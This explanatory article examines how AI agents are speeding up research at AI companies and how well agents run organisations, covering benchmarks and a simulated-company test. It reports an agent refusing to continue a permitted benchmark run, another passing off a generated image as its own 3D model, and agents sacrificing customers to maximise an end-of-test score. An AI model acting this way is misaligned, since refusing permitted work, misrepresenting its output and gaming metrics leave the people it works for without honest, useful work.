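An engineer who used to write 100 lines of code a day might now have Claude write them in a minute, then spend the day checking them. The AI's share of the code would rise from zero to 100%, but the project would move no faster. Something milder seems to have happened at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that each engineer now produces eight times as much code, and that human review has become the bottleneck.

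Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, a ten-week project might have five weeks of coding and five weeks of waiting for experiments, reviewing code and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the coding 52 times faster, the coding takes less than a day, but the project still takes just over five weeks. That makes the project 1.96 times as fast, and even instant coding would only make it twice as fast.

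The law is a little too pessimistic for a whole company, because a researcher waiting for one experiment can start another. But experiments need computing power, which OpenAI expects to become a more important limit as other limits disappear.

Research activity and progress diverged at OpenAI over the summer. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But on 7 August, OpenAI had placed new security restrictions on Astra, then its most capable model. In the following week, the processors allocated to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the loss. A count of experiments would barely reflect the fact that many of them now used weaker models.

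### Has the whole programme sped up?

The outside estimate comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November.

To measure the programme as a whole, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, and compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's result that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it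 did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used in training) did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its rough estimate that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the use of AI alone would make the programme about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. Most of that help comes from AI that assists researchers, and little so far from AI working by itself.

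Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that in informal Slack polls and interviews, people using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and feeling 12 times as productive doesn't mean the company as a whole works 12 times as fast.

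The 26% figure doesn't track the programme's speed closely either. METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of the work in February 2026, so AI-led work can hardly explain the first few months of the acceleration. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and AI that only assists could have contributed too.

There are good reasons to doubt that the rate of progress has doubled. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving faster on those than on the rest of research. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. For example, an increase from 10 index points a year to 20 is a doubling, but if the normal rate were 15, the speed-up over normal would be only a third.

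The number of models is also small, so a single jump can look like a lasting change of pace. thezvi, who finds the doubling believable, accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace changed only in a single jump, with the model Mythos. The case for a lasting change depends on unreleased models. A technical document for the model Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models, which outsiders can't test.

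The estimates have nevertheless risen. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. About six weeks before METR's report, the document for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's programme has probably sped up, but by much less than its figures for code or single tasks suggest. The evidence for a doubling is weaker, and there is no comparable outside estimate for OpenAI.

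### What an outside auditor would need to see

In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, which relied on a survey of 16 staff members. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the small sample, to how Anthropic framed the questions, and to Anthropic summarising evidence instead of showing it. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

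To check a figure like the 26%, an auditor would need the raw records for a random sample of tasks and the rules for counting and weighting them. People who had not seen the model's ratings could then grade the sample. A sample of 400 tasks would estimate the true share to within about four percentage points, if every task counted equally. The auditor should also interview some of the researchers, since the records don't show what they worked out in their heads. For OpenAI's success rates, the sample would have to include abandoned tasks and those with unclear outcomes.

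Experiments are the best way to measure the speed of a task. The company could randomly assign similar tasks to researchers with and without AI, and time both groups until someone had checked and accepted the work. This avoids asking people how much faster they think they work. The main drawback is that few researchers would want to give up their AI agents for a month.

Measuring the speed of the programme requires the most sensitive data. An auditor would need dated benchmark scores for every model, including unreleased ones and failures, to see whether the trend depends on a few favourable choices. Figures for computing power and staff numbers would help rule out extra processors or new hires as the explanation. METR received much of this, including training compute, headcount, agent spending and internal documents on what AI had contributed by itself. Anthropic withheld a few items it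 considered too sensitive.

Access to a company's private reports can change a reviewer's conclusions. METR read both the public and the private version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

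But readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

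That is a fair reason to keep the details from competitors, but more than one group of outsiders could still see them. A second team with the same access could repeat the analysis and publish only whether it agreed. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has said it will place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. An auditor also needs the right to say publicly what it was not allowed to see, and METR had that right and used it.

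## What does running an organisation require beyond completing tasks?

Agents now do much of the coding and experimenting at Anthropic and OpenAI, but people still decide what the companies work on. Running an organisation involves many decisions like that, and they rarely appear on anyone's list of tasks. Imagine a bakery with six staff. Its daily list might say to bake 200 loaves, serve the customers and pay the miller. The staff could tick off every item and the bakery could still fail, because it also has to:

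- choose goals, such as whether to supply restaurants or open a café
- divide the work, and decide who bakes when the baker is ill
- allocate money, perhaps between a new oven and a pay rise
- pass on information, so that the baker hears from the counter staff that the rye sells out by ten
- detect and repair errors, such as a batch without salt, before a customer finds them
- balance trying new products with making the ones that already sell
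- deal with outsiders, and decide what to buy from them rather than make (the choice behind Ronald Coase's theory of the firm)
- answer for the results, so that somebody pays the refund or goes to court if a customer falls ill.

Taking responsibility for results depends on law as well as ability. A court can fine the bakery's owner but has no obvious way to fine an AI model.

Managers make these decisions without knowing everything relevant. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist, made this the centre of his book *Administrative Behavior* (1947). Managers have too little information, time and brainpower to compare every option, so they look for one that is good enough, which Simon later called satisficing. For example, a baker who needs flour decides what price and quality she can accept and buys from the first mill that offers them. Simon thought organisations help by giving each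 person a narrow job, some standing rules and the information the job needs.

An AI agent can read far more than a baker, but it also has a budget and a limit on how much text it can take in at once. It will miss that the bakery's biggest customer is about to close unless somebody tells it or it checks. A realistic test of organisational ability would therefore withhold some facts and make the agent spend time or money to get them.

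In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), James March studied how organisations balance exploration, the search for new possibilities, with exploitation, the use of what already works. Exploitation usually succeeds sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that learns from its recent results tends to do more of it, and may become very good at something people no longer want. If the bakery's sourdough earns £300 a week and its first week of croissants earns £100, a manager who follows last week's figures will drop the croissants before anyone has learned to make them well. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made a similar mistake when they dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after bad early results.

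### Why high task scores don't add up

Even a very reliable worker can fail at a long project. Suppose a project has 200 steps, each step depends on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If nobody repairs any errors, the whole project has about a 13% chance of success (0.99²⁰⁰). If someone catches and repairs half of the errors in time, each step in effect succeeds 99.5% of the time, and the project's chance of success rises to about 37%.

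| Share of errors repaired | Chance of success, 99% reliable agent | Chance of success, 98% reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% |
| Half | 37% | 13% |
| Nine in ten | 82% | 67% |

The agent in the last column makes twice as many mistakes as the other agent, but with good repair it finishes the project five times as often as the other does without repair. A test that scored only single steps would rank the agent in the last column lower.

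The way an organisation divides its work also affects how much is lost when something goes wrong. In a 1962 essay, Simon imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, the unfinished assembly they are working on falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single piece, so he has to start the whole watch again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and joins them, so he loses at most one unit. If there is a 1% chance of a call each time a part is added, Tempus finishes about four watches in every 100,000 attempts, while Hora finishes about 90% of his units.

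Another approach, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes, is to have several agents do the same step and take a vote. If three agents each make errors 1% of the time, at least two will be wrong on about 0.03% of steps. A majority vote would then raise the chance of finishing all 200 steps to about 94%, for roughly three times the cost.

These figures all assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step, or by one agent, doesn't change the chance of another. Real errors tend to cluster. An agent might misunderstand the brief in one project out of ten and get 10% of that project's steps wrong, but make no mistakes in the other nine. Its average error rate would still be 1% per step, but it would finish about 90% of its projects instead of 13%. Clustering makes voting less effective, because three copies of one model may all misread an instruction in the same way and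 vote for the same wrong answer.

The calculation also treats every unrepaired error as fatal. That is reasonable for a proof, but a bakery can survive many late deliveries. So the 13% shows how quickly small errors can add up, but it isn't a forecast for any real company.

### What workplace tests measure

The test closest to office life is set in an imaginary software company. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 175 tasks in programming, project management, finance and other office work. The company has a code store, shared files, a task tracker and a chat service. Agents can use the chat to question colleagues, who are played by a language model and each have a name, a job and a set of responsibilities. In one finance task, the agent has to work out which director to ask about ambiguous points. Each task has several checkpoints, and agents earn points for reaching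 them.

The best agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. It completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. Half the credit for each task depends on finishing it, so the agent must have earned only about a quarter of the available points on the tasks it didn't finish. These results are too old to be good evidence about the models of late 2026. Xu and colleagues also warn against using them to judge whether AI could take over a whole job, because they cover only some of the tasks in any occupation.

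*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests single pieces of professional work. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations and were written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours and produces a document such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases.

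That figure is also from 2025, and the grading has weaknesses. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time, and some graders may have recognised the AI's work by its style. The larger limitation is that the test gives the agent all the necessary information in the prompt and allows one attempt. In an office, finding out what the boss wants can be a large part of the job. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, it did worse.

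*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has more recent scores. It tests AI systems on 240 projects assembled using past work bought from freelancers, including architectural plans, animated videos, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The AI passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

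When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Some failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On the 10 November leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 had 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 had 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra had 20.8%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

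Better models probably explain much of this rise, but the harness improved too. By July each agent had a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent to act as a demanding client, because agents tend to overrate their own work. This second agent sent the work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out.

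None of the three benchmarks covers more than a few of the bakery's functions:

| Function | TheAgentCompany | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | No, the task sets them | No, the prompt sets them | No, the client's brief sets them |
| Dividing work | Partly, in project-management tasks | No | No, it excludes team jobs |
| Allocating money | No budget to run | No budget to run | No, the testers fix the budget |
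| Passing on information | Yes, with simulated colleagues | No | No |
| Repairing errors | Within one task | Within one task | Within one project |
| Trying new things or using what works | No, tasks are separate | No, tasks are separate | No, projects are separate |
| Dealing with outsiders | Colleagues only | No | No, the client never replies |
| Answering for results | No | No | No |

Most of the gaps exist because a fair benchmark needs tasks that are the same for every model and gradable in a reasonable time, so its designers remove the clients who change their minds and the projects that take months. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examine GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect better scores to go with greater usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to show that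 AI could do a profession's work from end to end. Simulated companies such as MiniCorp are meant to test more of the missing functions together.

The Remote Labor Index also provides some evidence about the chain calculation. If every hour of work added the same risk of a fatal error, agents would pass less often on projects that took people longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such decline. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly. This suggests that, at least outside programming, the kind of work affects an agent's chances more than its length does. It doesn't refute the calculation, because hours of human work are only a rough guide to the number of steps an agent takes.

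The index's designers also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. They adjusted the judge until it matched human verdicts on older models, then used it on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its own 3D model, which was crude and malformed. A judge has to inspect the 3D file in the right software to notice this, and current agents are bad at operating such software. The AI judge therefore missed errors for some of the same reasons that the AI worker made them. An organisation that used one AI model both to do the work and to check it would probably repair fewer errors than its managers expected.

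### Why teams of agents fail

An organisation could also consist of many agents with different jobs. ChatDev, a research system, imitates a software company using agents in roles such as chief executive, product officer and programmer. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined ChatDev and six other multi-agent systems, which failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks.

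Six experts first read about 150 records of agents at work, each averaging more than 15,000 lines, and listed what went wrong. They ended up with 14 types of failure. A language model then used the list to label a full set of 1,642 records, after the researchers had checked that its labels mostly agreed with the experts'. The failures fell into three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Common examples |
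|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | Repeating a finished step; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Doing something other than what the agent had just reasoned; guessing instead of asking |
| Checking of the work | 23.5% | Stopping too early; checking only superficially |

In one case, a supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in to an account with an email address. The phone agent had read that the username had to be a phone number, but it reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor didn't ask why, and the login attempts kept failing. Human colleagues make the same mistakes, and a firm might deal with them by requiring anyone who reports a problem to say what would fix it.

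Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't solve these problems, because even very capable people can fail in a badly designed organisation. As evidence, they made two changes to ChatDev while keeping the same underlying model. In the original system, the product officer could end a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say improved task success by 9.4%. The original system had also approved a chess program because the code compiled, though it didn't follow the rules of chess. Adding a check of whether the finished program met its overall purpose improved task success by 15.6%.

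These experiments show that organisation matters, but they don't show that it matters more than the model. ChatDev still failed often after the changes, and the study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were far weaker than those of late 2026. Some of the failures also have little to do with teamwork, since a single agent can repeat a step or ignore its instructions. The study didn't compare the teams with single agents doing the same tasks, so its results don't show how many of the failures came from working as a team.

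The type of failure also seems to depend on how the agents work together. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which teams of agents had to estimate probabilities. When agents criticised each other's answers, the majority talked a minority out of the correct view. When each agent passed its work to the next, later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

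### When do more agents help?

Google researchers and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology provided the missing comparison with single agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They kept the tools and prompts the same and gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of steps in total. They tried four kinds of team:

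- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program puts their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, one agent gives out the work and checks it.
- In a decentralised team, every agent discusses the problem with every other.
- A hybrid team has a central agent but also lets the others talk among themselves.

The results varied widely between tasks. The table gives the percentage difference between each team's average score and a single agent's, so +80.8% for financial analysis means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

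| Type of task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Research on the web | +9.2% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Jobs at a computer's command line | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the regulatory filings while others read different sources, whereas a single agent has to read them in turn and may run out of steps. Planning in Minecraft is hard to divide because each move depends on the last. To build a certain kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and placed six blocks. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to build the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages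 about the other two.

Kim and colleagues draw three practical rules from their data. Teams tend to do worse on tasks that need many tools, because each agent's share of the budget is too small to use them all properly. Teams also tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain and coordination still takes as much effort. Finally, a team's work needs to be checked, because independent teams let more errors through than centralised ones.

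The 45% rule has an exception in the same data. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on common office tasks, even though the single agent completed 62.9% of them. The statistical model behind the rules explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations that the researchers held back to test it. For software faults and command-line jobs, each combination had only 20 tasks, so the small differences may be due to chance.

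Teams of agents got only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks wrong as single agents. The claim that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times is the one most likely to mislead, because those figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. Central checking is better on both measures, but the difference in tasks wrong is much smaller than the difference between 17.2 and 4.4.

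Giving a single agent and a team the same maximum number of steps doesn't guarantee that they cost the same to run either, since the single agent may finish early while the team is still exchanging messages. Kim and colleagues put coordination overhead at 58% for independent teams, 285% for centralised ones and 515% for hybrids. The teams' results would probably look worse at equal cost.

Later work has not settled how teams and single agents compare at equal cost. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in building web applications, each agent uses the fewest tokens when there are about eight agents, but total use keeps rising as agents are added. If four agents used 100,000 tokens each and eight used 80,000 each, for example, use per agent would fall but the total would rise from 400,000 to 640,000. Token counts also don't measure whether the application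 got better or was ready sooner, which a manager would want to know.

Frederick Brooks, who had managed large software projects at IBM, argued in a 1975 book that adding people to a late project makes it later, partly because they all have to talk to one another. Eight people can form 28 pairs, and sixteen can form 120. Organisations keep this manageable by having most people report to one manager, who then needs to know what everyone can do. *MonoScale* (2026) describes a team of ten AI agents that had to identify a material discussed in a scientific paper. The answer was in a microscope image, and one of the agents could read images, but the agent that assigned the work kept sending the question to a text-search specialist. A second version of the team succeeded because the assigning agent had first tested the other agents and kept notes on what they could do.

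OpenAI's 10,000 agents and Anthropic's 950 worked on tasks that suit large teams, because many agents can search for a proof or an enzyme at once without waiting for each other. Some of a company's work is like this, but many of its decisions are more like the Minecraft wall. For example, it should decide where a new shop will be before hiring staff for it.

Newer models may change these results in either direction. The latest models in Kim and colleagues' 260 main combinations were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they report that the relative merits of the team structures were consistent on other leading models not used to derive their rules. If their 45% rule still holds, teams will be worthwhile on fewer tasks as models improve, but better models may also be better at explaining, delegating and checking. It would help to repeat the experiment with models from late 2026, spending the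 same amount of money on each team and each single agent. Researchers could also let the agents choose their own structure. Kim and colleagues chose it for every run, so the agents never had to decide whether to work with other agents, or with how many.

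## How well do AI agents run simulated companies?

Agents have to make many more of an organisation's decisions themselves when researchers give them a whole simulated company to run. A simulation can fit a year or more of business into one test and start every model from the same position, and nobody gets hurt if the company fails. But it may not reflect how customers really behave, in which case a good score could show only that an agent has learned the simulation's rules.

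### A software company with $1 million

The most detailed of these tests is *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), from Princeton University. It puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, an imaginary company that sells software subscriptions. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent runs it for up to 500 simulated days, and the agent's score is the company's cash at the end. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the simulation stops.

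The agent has 34 tools, which let it set prices, buy advertising, pay for product development, rent computing capacity, fund customer support, post on a simulated social network and negotiate with business customers. It can use the tools as often as it likes before moving on to the next simulated week. It can also search a 19-table database of records such as orders, payments and support tickets, and write programs that analyse the records and act on the results.

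NovaMind's potential customers fall into 26 groups. Each customer has a budget and a minimum quality they will accept at each price, and the agent can see neither. Some groups stay hidden until the agent pays for market research. The agent also has to infer how satisfied customers are from cancellations, complaints and posts. Rivals release better products, the economy grows and shrinks, and customers become more or less demanding. This resembles Herbert Simon's picture of a manager, who has to decide with too little information and pay to get more.

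### From an advert to the bank account

The simulator works out what an advert achieves in several steps. It first calculates how many people from a group will consider the product that day:

expected prospects = reputation × room left in the market × season × state of the economy × reaction to the company's posts × demand surge × (prospects from adverts + referrals from existing customers)

It then draws the actual number at random around this average. Because the factors multiply, an advert brings in half as many people if the company's reputation in that group is half as good.

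Each prospect then subscribes if the product's quality meets the minimum they would accept at that price. Otherwise, the company loses the money it spent advertising to them. Subscribers pay every 30 days, while the company pays for the advert immediately and for computing and support every day.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent spends $1,000 on a channel that would normally bring in 20 prospects. NovaMind's reputation factor is 0.8 and the other factors are all 1, so the channel brings in 16. Half of them subscribe at $25 a month. After computing and support costs, the eight subscribers bring in $160 a month. If none of them ever cancels, the company gets its $1,000 back with the seventh payment. If 10% of the remaining subscribers cancel between payments, it takes ten payments, or about 300 days. If 20% cancel, the company never gets its money back, because the shrinking payments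 total less than $800.

Whether an advert makes money therefore depends on what the agent does about quality and support months later, and on when it buys the advert. With 10% cancelling, an advert bought after about day 200 would lose money, because the simulation would end before the tenth payment.

An agent could reduce cancellations by spending more on development, but the returns diminish. Doubling the development budget for one customer group from $6,000 to $12,000 a day increases the daily gain in quality by only about 55%. When a rival launches something better, customers expect more, and those who were only just satisfied may cancel. Unhappy customers who leave also damage the company's reputation, which makes later adverts less effective.

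Rivals copy general improvements more easily than those aimed at one group. Claude Fable 5, the most successful model, spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular groups, while Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run, spent 11%. Claude Opus 4.8 spent 51% and Qwen 3.7 Max spent 25%. This fits the idea that targeting helps, but the models also differ in many other ways.

The agent also has to find out which advertising channel suits each group. With five channels, choosing at random would put 20% of the money into the best one. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did better than that. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 did worse, although the database records which channel each customer came from.

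### What the agents earned

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times. In their revised paper of July 2026, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with. The table shows some of the results, along with a rule-based baseline, a fixed strategy that uses no language model.

| Player | Best final cash | Runs that went bankrupt |
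|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | $15.76 million | None (one run) |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | None of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

Some of the losses came from too much caution. Opus 4.7 wrote notes to itself about waiting, spending less and protecting its cash, but even in its best run it lost 93% of the money because its company had few customers and still had to pay its running costs. Fable 5 instead spent so much on development and advertising that its balance fell to about $626,000 by day 30, and it kept changing its plan until late in the run.

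The best agents analysed their records in some detail. On day 231, Opus 4.8 sorted customers by plan and apparent loyalty, then checked who had renewed. Among customers who seemed loyal, 71% on one plan had cancelled, compared with 3% on another. It used these rates to predict the following week's income. On day 469, Fable 5 wrote a program to forecast its final balance. The central estimate was $12.60 million, and the actual final balance was $12.63 million.

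Good forecasting is part of management, and Chen and colleagues found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 predicted their cash four weeks ahead much better than three of the weakest models did. They also counted how often agents used the word "if" in their notes, as a sign of planning for different outcomes. This measure is less convincing, because an agent could use the word often and still plan badly.

The score also rewards some decisions that would be strange in a real company. GPT-5.6 Sol built up its customer base faster than the other leading models, then let it fall to zero by day 420. Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of its best run. Fable 5 still had about 7,000 customers in the final weeks, but it planned to cut its weekly operations budget, which pays for support and reliability, from $35,000 in week 68 to $14,000 in week 71.

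These moves make sense when only cash on day 500 counts, but a real owner would also care about how the company does after that. Someone buying NovaMind would pay for 7,000 subscribers, but would pay little more than the bank balance if it had none. A fairer test might count the income that the remaining customers are likely to bring in, or leave the agent unsure when the simulation will end.

### One good run in three

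Judging models by the best of three runs makes erratic ones look better than they are, just as announcing only the accepted papers does for a system that writes many. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run ended with $11.31 million, but its other two went bankrupt at around day 190. Counting those as zero, its average was about $3.8 million. Fable 5's average is between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, because one of its runs went bankrupt and another ended somewhere between zero and its best result. An investor choosing a manager would want to know the average and the risk of bankruptcy as well as the best result.

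All the runs also used the same random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events. This makes the comparison between models fairer, because each faces much the same market. But an approach that suits this market might fail in one where a rival launches earlier or a slump comes in the first year. Fable 5's best run cost $265 in model fees, so three runs on each of ten seeds would cost about $8,000.

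The single seed also makes contamination more likely. Chen and colleagues have published full records of what every agent did. A later model trained on these records could learn in advance which customers to pursue and which channels to use. Testing new models on secret seeds would help, though the rules of the simulator would still be public.

### What the rule-based baseline shows

The baseline beat every model in the July results with a simple strategy. It sets its prices once and sells to a single customer group. Each day it spends $6,000 on improving the product for that group and $200 on general development. From day 20 it also spends $750 a day on advertising. It sets support spending by the number of customers, adjusts its computing capacity each week, and stops optional spending if its cash falls to $100,000. It never negotiates, reads the social network or does market research.

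The baseline, a few lines of code, had two advantages over the AI agents, so its results don't show that simple code manages a company better than the best AI models. Its designers tried 24 combinations of settings on the same seed and kept the most profitable. The code also had access to the simulator's table of advertising channels, so it always bought the best one, while the agents had to spend money to find out which was best.

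A fairer test would choose the baseline's settings on some seeds and test them on others. It would also make the baseline find out which advertising channel works, perhaps by splitting its advertising money equally for a few weeks. Results for the other settings would help too, because if most of the 24 combinations made millions, simple persistence would be enough to beat the agents, whereas if only one or two did, the baseline's success would depend much more on the search for the best settings. The paper gives the final cash only for the winning strategy, which earned the same whether it stopped optional spending at $100,000 or $300,000.

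The baseline had these advantages, but it still shows that a company could make a lot of money in this market by choosing one group and continuing to invest in it, even without the agents' extra tools. Most of the agents lost money despite having more information than the baseline about everything except advertising.

A second useful baseline would be a company that does nothing and pays only for the smallest computing capacity. It would show which agents did worse than if they had taken no action. This matters most for the 50-day version of the test, in which none of the models tested made a profit, according to the July paper. Fifty days may be too short for investments to pay off, as Fable 5's early losses suggest, but an agent that realised this could have kept nearly all its money by spending very little.

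### A ceiling nobody could reach

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent could earn at most about $2.2 billion, and Fable 5's best run reached 0.6% of that. To calculate this maximum, they start with $6.69 billion in revenue from selling to all 26 groups at the highest price each would pay, and subtract $2.16 billion in costs. They then multiply the result by 0.49 to allow for delays, slow negotiations and customers lost through unresolved problems.

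The estimate assumes that the company can pay for everything when it needs to. Just the development aimed at particular groups costs $424 million, an average of about $850,000 a day. A company that starts with $1 million could afford one day of this. It would first have to grow from its own profits, because the simulation doesn't let it borrow or raise money from investors. Chen and colleagues accept that the figure is a rough guide to the room for improvement and not a strategy they have shown to work.

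Scores from human players would make the agents' results easier to interpret, but the published results include none. If experienced founders with the same tools usually finished with $100 million, the agents would be poor managers. If the founders usually went bankrupt, the agents' results would reflect the difficulty of the game more than their management ability.

### The same model in different software

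The harness affects the results a great deal. Chen and colleagues found that some existing harnesses couldn't manage an agent's memory reliably over 500 days, so they wrote a simple one. At the start of each simulated week, it removes the record of what the agent has done and leaves only the instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit.

Chen and colleagues then tried Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the programming harnesses sold by the models' own makers. Both models took far fewer actions per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect this is because the harnesses' built-in instructions are written for software engineering, but they couldn't fully inspect the harnesses to confirm this.

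A low score may therefore mean that a model can't manage a company, or only that its software harness leads it to finish quickly. The combined score is still useful to a company deciding whether to use an agent, because the company would have to buy or build a harness too. It is less useful for predicting what the same model will do with a better harness next year.

### Scores that fell by millions

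The results looked very different a month earlier. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports the first results to include Fable 5, which were published in June.

| Player | Best final cash, June | Best final cash, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $33,000 |
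| Rule-based baseline | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |

Three models beat the baseline in June but none did in July, and the July paper doesn't explain the change. Parts of its text are also out of date. The abstract still says that only Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 finished above $1 million, but the results table lists GPT-5.5 at $33,000 and ranks two other models above Opus 4.8.

Fable 5's June result of $47.15 million came partly from Opus 4.8. Fable 5 refused to continue in one run, and in the other two it sometimes refused a request, which went to Opus 4.8. None of its three July runs is listed as a refusal, and one went bankrupt after about 385 days, so Chen and colleagues had evidently run it again. But this can't explain why Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did so much worse.

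Luck could explain some of the fall. With only three runs per model, a new set can easily produce a much lower best score, and GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point in July before losing nearly all of it. But the scores of all three leading models fell, by about 73% to more than 99%, and it would be a coincidence if all three were unlucky at once.

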